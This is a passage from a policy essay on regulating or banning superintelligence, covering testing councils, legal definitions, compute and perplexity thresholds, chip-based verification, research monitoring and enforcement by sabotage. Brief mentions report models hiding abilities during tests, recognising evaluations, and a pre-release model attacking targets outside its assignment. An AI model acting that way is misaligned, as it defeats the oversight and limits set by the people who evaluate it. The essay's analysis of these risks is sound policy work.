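The second problem is expertise. Staff need to know frontier models well to design a good test for deception or hacking, and most people with that knowledge already work for the companies. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute says fewer than 1 per cent of people with PhDs in AI go into government, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The new body might therefore borrow engineers from developers or adopt the developers' own tests. The people best able to notice that a test is too easy would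 then work for companies that benefit from an easy test. Nguyen and colleagues add that outside testers now get access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and only with the company's consent. A company may therefore refuse to give its next model to a tester who causes trouble.

Staff also have a reason not to become known for delaying a big release, because they may later want to work for the companies whose models they test. Someone with three years of testing experience is valuable to those companies, which can probably pay much more. Brokers' representatives are a minority on the existing organisation's board, but its public members may also develop conflicts of interest over time.

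After some years, a council funded by AI developers might approve almost everything without anyone having broken a rule. It might also write requirements that its largest funders already meet but a new company can't afford to.

Nguyen and colleagues think better design can prevent much of this. They would bar whoever defines "safe" and "tested" from taking any industry money. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of public service, such as the RAND research organisation, would carry out the evaluations. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. Stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in return for service would make testing a distinct profession.

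Keeping AI companies from funding the standards looks like the most useful of these measures, because it removes the simplest way to pressure the people who write them. The money would then have to come from elsewhere, probably Congress. It is harder to keep testers from joining AI companies, because a rule strict enough to stop them would also discourage many of the best candidates from becoming testers.

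ARI would have the government set and enforce the standards, and carry out the independent checks itself until there were trustworthy private auditors. The government would still approve those auditors and could act if they failed. This shifts influence from the companies to whoever controls the government. After June 2026 that is a serious drawback, unless the law also limits what officials can do and lets companies appeal.

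### Whether the UN could act in time

A UN body would be less exposed to pressure from one president or a few companies, but it might be too slow, especially if it had to consult all 193 member states. The UN's scientific panel on AI won't publish its full report until 2027, whereas the American government imposed its restrictions, negotiated over them and lifted them in less than three weeks.

The UN can move quickly when the major powers want the same thing. The Security Council adopted a binding resolution against terrorism 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, have the leading AI companies. States could get around the veto by agreeing in advance that an official may act alone for a short time, as the director-general could under MIRI's draft treaty. They would then have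 to give up some control before knowing whose model the official would stop.

### What a council needs in order to refuse

The existing and proposed bodies differ most in whether they need a developer's cooperation and whether anyone can check their decisions.

| Body | Can it examine a model without the company's consent? | Can it stop a release? | Can a company challenge its decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
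| In-house council | It belongs to the company | Only with management's support | Managers can overrule it |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | No | There is no binding decision to challenge |
| European Commission | Yes, for models the AI Act covers | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Yes, in the EU's courts |
| US Commerce Department in June 2026 | No general right to do so | Yes, indirectly, through export controls | Yes, though a secret letter with few reasons is hard to contest |
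| Hassabis's proposed body, compulsory stage | Yes, as a condition of sale in the United States | Yes, in the United States | Depends on the final design |

A council that relies on developers for access can't refuse a model they don't show it. A council with full access but no legal authority can only publish a warning, and only if its contract allows that. A council meant to prevent loss of control also needs some power over training and internal testing, where the break-ins of 2026 began.

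The council also needs to publish a standard before the dispute begins. Otherwise, a company can't tell what it must do, and a court can't judge whether officials treated the company fairly.

Much depends on what happens if the council runs out of time. Under a voluntary 30-day review, a company may release its model on the thirty-first day even if the testers haven't finished, so it benefits if the council is short of staff. If the law instead keeps the model off the market until the testers decide, every month of delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to want the council to have enough staff.

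## Whether a law can define superintelligence and say when a ban ends

Clear rules matter even more under a ban than under a council. Under the congressional bill, for example, violators could go to prison. Legislators would have to state, in words a court could apply, which systems the ban covers and what must happen before anyone can lift it.

The word "superintelligence" has also become less precise. According to Common Dreams, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American government documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A statute can define the term for itself, so the wording of its definition is important.

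### Three places to draw the line

Legislators can define the banned systems by general ability, by particular dangerous abilities, or by the computing that goes into training them.

| Where the line falls | What it could catch wrongly | What it could miss | Could a developer know in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability: exceeding humans in most domains | A system that excels at mathematics, law and programming but poses little danger | A system that is superhuman only at hacking and persuasion | Not reliably; it has to test the trained model |
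| Dangerous ability: resisting shutdown or disempowering a government | Tools that defenders use to find security flaws | Dangers nobody listed, and abilities a model hides during tests | Not reliably, and some abilities are too dangerous to test fully |
| Input: training above a set number of operations | Large models with harmless uses | Smaller models trained with better methods, and models improved after training | Yes, from the chips and time the run needs |

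### General ability, tested on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the congressional bill. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios.

Astra is far better than almost everyone at hard mathematics. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that it scored 97.6 per cent on the 43 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level questions. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, on a slightly different set of problems.

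Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, are harder to interpret. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7 per cent using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation considers the lower score the fair comparison with other models, but a court might want to know what the system can do at its best. The first summary by Sanders and Casar covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach the threshold, and changing the harness seems fairly easy.

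thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the October 2025 statement, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Astra doesn't meet that description, since even its higher score on the puzzles only roughly matches people. It arguably was superintelligence under the bill's earlier "match or exceed" wording. The bill now requires AI to exceed humans across "most domains", and whether Astra does so depends on what counts as a domain and whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best expert.

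Legislators could borrow a list of domains from a 2025 paper by Tegmark, Bengio and others, which Marketing AI Institute describes in *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. The paper divides intelligence into ten areas, including reasoning, mathematics and memory. It defines AGI as matching a well-educated adult across them, and scores GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at 57 per cent. If a law used these areas and took "most" to mean six, it would ban a system that beat everyone in six areas but couldn't retain information from one day to the next, while allowing one that beat everyone in five and had an excellent memory, even if the second system was much more dangerous.

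Any tests in the law would also go out of date. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, notes that until about a decade ago it was easy to name things that most people could do and AI couldn't. By 2025 it had become difficult to make a lasting benchmark. An agency could keep replacing the tests, but then a model that was legal when a company began training it might be illegal by the time training finished.

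### Dangerous abilities and the AI already in use

Tegmark would leave superintelligence out of the law. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate from November 2025, he proposed that legislators name the harms society won't accept and make companies show independent experts that their systems won't cause those harms. He warned against making the list too specific, since a ban on medicines that cause babies to be born without arms or legs would still allow a medicine that damaged their kidneys.

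The congressional bill does list six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, on 19 November 2026 that this would outlaw AI that leading companies are already developing.

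The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen notes that, according to the sponsors' own press release, current models can automate research to build smarter AI. People might argue about how much acceleration is "greatly", he writes, but the bill doesn't qualify "automate". The press release also says current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed characteristic.

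His argument is about the precursor clause and doesn't establish that current AI meets the definition of superintelligence, but a company could face the same penalties for breaking either rule. The clause's reach depends on whether a system must automate all of AI research or only some of it. OpenAI said on 6 September that its AI could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A court that accepted this partial automation as enough would probably have to apply the ban to OpenAI.

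The press release, as the Orlando Advocate published it, also gives some support to a narrower reading, because Casar describes the target as AI that develops new AI "instead of humans", which suggests fuller automation. American courts might agree, since they tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But Casar also says the bill would "immediately halt" such dangerous abilities. He may intend to stop some current systems, in which case what Schlangen sees as a flaw is partly intended. Leaving the question to a judge would still be a mistake. The present bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it, but Casar has since suggested a separate "skinny bill" on the subject, which could.

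Hacking ability is easier to measure. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, one that tampers with software other people rely on, against targets outside its assignment. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A law would have to specify whether officials should judge a model with its filters on or off. If they judged Astra with its filters on, a company could legally possess a dangerous model that a thief might steal and run without them. But judging it with the filters off would make the model illegal however good its safeguards were.

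According to Schlangen, the bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Developers know that training can produce abilities they didn't predict, so a prosecutor could argue that just starting a large training run was reckless.

### Computing power and perplexity

A limit on computing power avoids that problem, because the developer knows how much a training run will use before starting it. That is a big advantage in a criminal law, even though computing power is only a rough guide to ability.

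OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he gives the logarithm of several models' perplexity on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, started producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

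If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of 37 per cent to the piece of text that actually came next. GPT-4 assigned 40 per cent, and the mathematics model 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

A developer can measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching a limit. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing would miss. But it misses some improvements. As thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from step-by-step reasoning. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would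 probably have allowed GPT-5.2 too.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total error of 200 on the logarithmic scale. One divides the text into 250 pieces, so its score, the average error per piece, is 0.8. The other uses 200 larger pieces and scores 1.0. A law against models that score below 0.9 would ban only the first, and its maker could avoid the ban by using larger pieces.

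Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring the error per byte instead, which would give both models the same score. His company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, but the comparison was possible only because Microsoft had OpenAI's test text and divides text the same way. A regulator would need its own test text and have to keep it secret, or companies could train on it. They might also leave similar material out of their training data to make a capable model look weak.

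Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems. He also acknowledges that no model can predict text perfectly and that nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity score. As models approach that score, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so equal steps between legal limits would allow larger jumps in ability each time. He has not set a first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

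Perplexity would work better as a trigger for an official review than as the definition of a crime. A regulator could stop a training run at 0.70 and test the model for dangerous abilities without claiming that 0.71 was safe. OpenAI accepts in *People must remain in control of the future* that interpreting shared standards will require "some degree of judgment". Licensing bodies normally use such judgment, but it isn't a good basis for sending someone to prison.

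### Whether anyone can show safety before building

Even a perfect definition would not settle how a ban ends. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised this problem when the October 2025 statement came out. He was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and has since joined OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, whose blog he launched with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026).

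Ball argued in the debate with Tegmark that researchers can't learn whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that they have to build "at least big parts of it" and study them under confinement. If the ban forbids that, nobody can ever meet the statement's condition of a scientific consensus on safety. If governments make an exception, one approved group gets a monopoly.

In his original post, which Marketing AI Institute quotes, Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", because it would give the technology to governments that already control armies and police. He later wrote that he would have kept quiet if the statement had opposed superintelligence forever, as thezvi records. He objected to the condition that safety be proven first. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement and had assumed that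 the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

Ball's objection is therefore much less of a problem for people who would accept a permanent ban. Those who hope to build superintelligence one day need to answer it, and at least three answers are available.

Researchers could learn from weaker systems, for example by hiding a harmful goal in a model, seeing whether a separate team can find it, and repeating the exercise with more capable models. If detection kept working as the models improved, researchers would have some reason to expect it to work on the next one. But Pachocki expects existing methods of checking alignment to get worse as models advance, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested, so the evidence would be weakest near superintelligence, where people would need it most.

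Theory might provide a guarantee before anyone builds the system. Tegmark's example is a nuclear reactor, whose builder must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can do this because they understand the physics. Earlier in the debate, Ball had pointed out that aviation regulators check parts such as turbine blades against detailed standards and don't require proof that an aircraft will never crash. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. A mathematical proof would also cover only the goals and limits that people had written down, so it wouldn't remove the loopholes that worry Bengio.

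thezvi doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That level would have to be very low. If the yearly chance of extinction were one in 10,000, as in the reactor rule, the expected loss would still be 800,000 lives a year.

Granting permission in stages looks like the most practical answer. Tegmark compares AI research to work on dangerous viruses, which laboratories do under four levels of containment. A regulator could let developers build a somewhat more capable model at a secure site, with no internet connection and outside inspectors present, and allow the next step only if they met conditions set beforehand. Several laboratories could qualify, so the government wouldn't have to create a monopoly. Ball would still be right about the last stage, because the first group allowed to build a superintelligence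 would have it before anyone else. And if ability jumped suddenly at the final step, success at the earlier stages might not make that step safe.

### Who would lift the ban

"Broad scientific consensus" could mean agreement among AI researchers, many of whom work for companies that want to build superintelligence, or among scientists generally, most of whom know little about it. A panel might include both AI researchers and other scientists but exclude anyone with a financial interest. The UN's scientific panel is one possible model, though its members weren't chosen for this job.

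A simple vote would be a poor test. Suppose 90 per cent of the panel think a proposed system carries no risk of extinction, and 10 per cent put the risk at one in ten. That would look like a broad consensus, but the average estimate would be 1 per cent, or an expected 80 million deaths. The panel should give probabilities for a particular system under particular safeguards, and publish the dissenters' reasons. Before the panel reported, outside teams could spend a year trying to defeat the safeguards. If they succeeded, the developer would have to fix the problem and restart the year of testing.

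Elected representatives, rather than scientists, could make the final decision. A separate Senate bill from 2025, in the text on Congress.wiki, would create a federal programme to test AI systems and help Congress judge whether they could reach superintelligence or escape human control. Congress would then decide what to do. The programme would also draw up options for government oversight, including nationalisation, which would be close to the government monopoly that Ball fears.

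"Strong public buy-in" is harder to measure. Polls are cheap, but the answers depend on the wording, and most people would have had little reason to study the evidence. A referendum would be more formal, though the United States doesn't hold national ones. A more workable test might be a two-thirds vote in the legislature after the scientists report, followed by a second vote after the next election, so that voters could remove representatives who had approved something they opposed. Under an international ban, each member country might hold its own votes, but a single refusal could keep the ban in place everywhere.

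The public might also refuse to end a ban for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ball expects that people whose jobs or businesses are threatened will use any approval system to block AI, perhaps by demanding that a model cause no unemployment. They could do so under the October statement, which requires public support as well as safety. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people should have a say in a technology that could put them out of work without physically harming them.

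The American bill's ban is nominally permanent, but it would be easier to undo, because a later Congress could repeal it even if scientists had not found superintelligence to be safe.

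## Whether a ban could be verified and enforced

Even with a precise definition of superintelligence, a ban would be little use if nobody could tell when someone was building it. American prosecutors could charge a company that trained an illegal model in California, but if a government trained one in secret, other governments would have to detect it and then decide how to respond. Arms negotiators call the detection step verification, and most plans for it start with computer chips.

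### Why chips

Advanced AI needs skilled people, training methods, data and chips. People can move abroad, and anyone can copy methods and data over the internet, but chips are physical and hard to make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory they need. The main exception is China's own chip industry, which is growing.

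Frontier training also takes thousands of chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The transmission lines for a site that size are visible in satellite images.

Thierer's objection that computing power is easy to get is therefore true of ordinary computers but much less true of the chips that train frontier models. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites his argument that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling the world's computer networks, which he considers unrealistic at best. Mueller's argument will become more persuasive if developers learn to train large models on scattered machines.

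Controls on chips work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a forbidden model would have no way to prove to a rival that it had kept no copy.

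### Finding the chips

Millions of AI chips already existed by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Under MIRI's draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit of sixteen H100s and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

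Governments could check chip owners' declarations against manufacturers' sales records. They could also look for unusual electricity use, though some factories use as much power as a large data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check for hidden AI chips.

Smuggled chips are harder to trace, because the records stop at the last honest buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, despite American export controls. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret project if someone gathered them in one place.

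Catching a government that hides its own chips is harder still. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips if they expected a ban, and might refuse to let foreigners into military data centres. The draft treaty allows up to twenty surprise inspections of suspected sites a year in each country, and gives the host 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A refusal would make the other country suspicious, but it wouldn't show what was in the building. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives countries no right to refuse an inspection.

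New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than twenty plants that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the plant and check that it reached a declared data centre. MIRI's draft would halt production wherever inspectors couldn't do this. A country could try to build a secret plant, but new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Tracking new chips doesn't remove the danger from old ones, because a hidden stock of 10,000 chips can train the same model however small its share of the world's supply.

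### What sixteen chips can do

Sixteen H100 chips running half the time need about two weeks to perform 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's draft starts to require approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the level it prohibits. Scher and colleagues give half these times because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the chips can do twice as fast.

The table extends these figures to larger hidden sites. Its power figures cover only the chips, and its last two columns come from Scher and colleagues. Their timetable allows much longer than 120 days for the smallest clusters, but their treaty text does not.

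| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How easy to find | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 weeks | 4 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Becoming difficult | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
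| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy | Day 1 |

The worrying sites are those with between 100 and a few thousand chips, because a site with sixteen, though hard to find, is too slow to matter much, and one with 100,000 is impossible to hide for long. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford, and those chips could exceed the treaty's limit in less than a month.

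Experts disagree about how large a data centre must be for outsiders to detect it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find those with around 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart more cautiously suggest that searches might work above 50,000, and prefer to track the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends satellite images, cameras and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, but concedes that inspectors would struggle to find an underwater or otherwise well-concealed site.

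Several small sites could also work together. If pooling were perfectly efficient, twenty-five sites with sixteen chips each could do in two months what one site does in four years. Pooling is less efficient than that because the chips have to exchange data over slow connections, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that pooled sites could still exceed the treaty's limit. It recommends chip tracking, memory limits and rewards for whistleblowers.

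One secret training run of 10²⁴ operations would not be a catastrophe today. It would probably produce a model somewhat weaker than DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much computing and can be downloaded by anyone. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than six years with 1,000 chips. So inspectors would not have to find every small site immediately, as long as training methods stayed roughly as they are.

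### Telling training from ordinary use

Even if inspectors find every large data centre, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. MIRI's draft would let people go on using existing models, so a data centre full of busy chips could be legal. From outside, a site that answers customers' questions can look much like one that trains a new model.

One approach is for the operator to record every job the chips run, and for inspectors to check that the time unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden one. A site with 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 3 per cent of that, so the operator would have to account for roughly 97 per cent of the year.

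To check that the records are true, inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs at another data centre and see whether the results match. Both countries would have to trust that data centre not to leak the code and model weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the cables between chips. Chips training a model constantly send each other large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while a chip answering a customer mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't easily train a large model together, and inspectors wouldn't need to see the code. The slow connections would hinder legitimate work with images and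 video. A group of 128 H100s could also reach 10²⁴ operations alone in about six months, so enforcing MIRI's limit would require smaller groups or additional checks.

In the longer run, engineers could help police a ban by sealing each AI chip in a box with a small secure processor that records or restricts what the chip does. The box would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The American and Chinese governments would both have to trust the processor, though each would have good reason to suspect the other of building in a back door.

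The estimates below are from Scher and Thiergart's survey, which assumes strong political support.

| Check | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Under a year | Misses smuggled and hidden chips |
| Inspections and chip counts | Under a year | Countries must admit foreign inspectors |
| Satellite images | Under a year | Can't distinguish AI from other data centres |
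| Tamper-evident chips | 1 to 5 years | Reveal tampering but don't prevent it |
| Locating chips by timed signals | 2 to 4 years | A stolen key could fake a chip's location |
| Secure processor sealed in with the chip | 1 to 2 years, then about a year to make and fit | Each side must trust the design |

The checks that could begin within a year require people to enter buildings, which governments dislike. Less intrusive checks don't yet exist in a form that could withstand a determined state. A 2024 study estimated that work on secure chips would take two to five years, and in November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that study.

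MIRI's draft would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. An inspector can easily confirm that a chip has no power. But people would then lose the AI services those chips provided, which is a far greater loss than the ban's supporters intend.

### How better methods weaken the limit

The biggest weakness of a limit on computing is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The sixteen hidden chips now need four years to match a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in three years the same chips would need less than eight weeks.

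Threefold is also the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, which run up to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve after only one year of progress what takes 6 × 10²⁵ today, more than twice the 2.7 × 10²⁵ that the slower rate gives after three. The difference matters a great deal to anyone planning inspections. A single H100, working half the time for a year, performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations. It would take almost four years of progress at the slow rate, but only about one at the fast rate, before that chip could match today's 10²⁴ run in a year.

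These calculations assume that progress would continue at its current pace, but a ban would probably slow it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence on both sides. Some of the most important improvements in training help mainly in very large models, so researchers would struggle to discover or test them under a cap. But researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and MIRI's draft would let anyone own twice that amount without monitoring.

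A cap on chips alone would leave much research untouched. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic at the slowest estimate of progress, since a low cap could remain useful for several years, but it is about right near the top of the range.

### Watching the researchers

Research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips, which they can count. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether people are doing forbidden research, and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary spying would be the best ways to find secret projects. A secret laboratory would have to recruit from the small number of people who know how to improve frontier models, some of whom would presumably share the fears behind the ban. Governments could offer informants and their families asylum. They could also pay informants, as the US Securities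 and Exchange Commission does with 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries, perhaps with a home government official present. The official's presence might protect the researcher from abuse, but would also discourage anyone in a secret state-run project from admitting anything. Scher suggests lie detectors as an extra check, but acknowledges that their reliability isn't scientifically established. Interviews are probably more useful for noticing that a well-known specialist has disappeared from public work than for getting a confession.

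Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to run their existing models, so they would need closer monitoring. Full-time auditors could work in their offices, as government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. AI could scan the companies' code for forbidden methods and alert a person only when it found something. Inspectors could also examine every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar techniques. This check would also help against secret projects, because a team that made a discovery on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a larger cluster.

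Making the research illegal would by itself stop much of it, since most researchers want a salary and don't want to go to prison. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls this speculative. Effort might also be the wrong thing to measure if AI systems do more of the research. Fewer people would then be able to defect or tell friends what they were working on, so a ban that relied on human informants might get less effective each year that governments delayed it. On the other hand, monitoring an AI system closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

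Enforcing a ban would considerably restrict scientific freedom. For example, a doctoral student with a new way to train language models might have to ask an official whether it was legal to write it down. MIRI's draft would forbid people to do, fund, teach or publish prohibited research. It would also restrict work on more efficient chips, because a hidden data centre that used less electricity would be harder to find. Scher's list includes official review of papers before publication, monitoring software on researchers' work computers, and secure offices where they could not take their own phones.

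The United States has restricted some science before. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this violated freedom of speech. AI research would be harder to restrict, because the methods that improve a chatbot may also improve a tool for discovering medicines. Officials would have to decide which work served a permitted application and which advanced general ability.

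Scher warns that governments could misuse these checks to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research, and he is unsure how well the checks would work. He worries most about secret data centres, where a project could test its ideas without using monitored chips. The case for restricting research therefore depends partly on how well inspectors can find chips. If they miss many small clusters, the restrictions would mostly burden honest researchers while secret projects continued.

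### Sanctions, sabotage and force

If sanctions failed to stop a country working toward superintelligence, or if there was no time for them, MIRI's draft would let a member sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, or destroy them with military force. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and bases them on the right of self-defence, although international lawyers have long disputed when that right allows a country to strike first.

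The draft also includes safeguards against abuse. A member would need credible evidence, and its action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The member would have to say publicly, as soon as security allowed, what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. But the council needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so it could hardly condemn either of them.

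In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since joined Meta, proposed a way the great powers could deter each other without a treaty. They called it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. Under this proposal, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage the project, at first through spying and covert cyberattacks and in the extreme by bombing data centres. If each state knows this, none has much to gain from rushing to superintelligence.

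Enforcement by sabotage does not require rivals to trust each other or sign anything. But they must know what the others are building, and a dangerous training run is much harder to recognise than a missile launch. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack, whereas here it has to act before anyone has attacked it, based on a judgment about what a half-trained model might become. Sabotage may also only cause a delay, because a country that loses a data centre may still have the weights, the researchers and a second data centre that nobody has found.

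Enforcing a ban by force could start the kind of war that the ban is supposed to make less likely. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, even if Beijing called it enforcement. The evidence could also be wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 suspicious buildings, one of which hides an illegal project, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify an illegal site 99 per cent of the time but wrongly flag 2 per cent of the legal ones. They would flag about 21 buildings, of which 20 would be legal. The treaty's allowance of twenty inspections a year would cover nearly all of them, but a state that bombed one without inspecting it would have about a 95 per cent chance of hitting a legal site.

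Scher and colleagues reply that states would act against a threat this serious whether or not a treaty mentioned it. They think it is safer to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and how it would end, because governments would then know what to avoid. They also think leaders who understood the danger would accept limited strikes rather than let anyone build a superintelligence.

The first part of this reply is convincing. Clear rules and regular inspections should make a mistaken attack less likely than under deterrence alone, which leaves each side guessing. The second part holds only if the country under attack shares the attacker's fears. If its leaders think superintelligence is safe, or that the accusation is a pretext, they will see the attack as an ordinary act of war, and a country that never joined the ban is not bound by a promise not to retaliate. Threats of force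 are therefore most believable against companies and weaker states. Neither the United States nor China could safely use them against the other, so a ban would probably last only as long as both governments wanted it to.

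## Whether governments would agree

Nobody can force the United States or China to accept a ban, so each would join only if it expected to be better off inside the ban than outside it. Critics of a ban think neither government would ever expect this, while supporters think both would once their leaders understood the danger. In game-theory terms, the two sides assume different payoffs, and writing these out shows where they disagree.

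### Two versions of the race

The race argument holds that each power gains by continuing to develop advanced AI, whatever the other does. Chatham House, a London think tank, says governments believe superintelligence would give the winner an advantage that no rival could match, so they see losing the race as a threat to national survival. Each cell in the table below gives the American score and then the Chinese one, from 4 for a country's favourite outcome to 1 for its least favourite.

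| The race argument | China stops | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China stops, the United States scores 4 by continuing, because it then has superintelligence to itself, and 3 by stopping. If China continues, the United States scores 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. China faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both continue and score 2, although both would prefer to stop together and score 3.

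A treaty could still work in this game if it changed the scores. For example, if inspectors could detect a breach within two months, a government that cheated would gain a lead of about two months, and sanctions might outweigh that gain. But no treaty would help if one government preferred racing to a mutual halt because it expected to win. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, sometimes sounds as if he prefers racing. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

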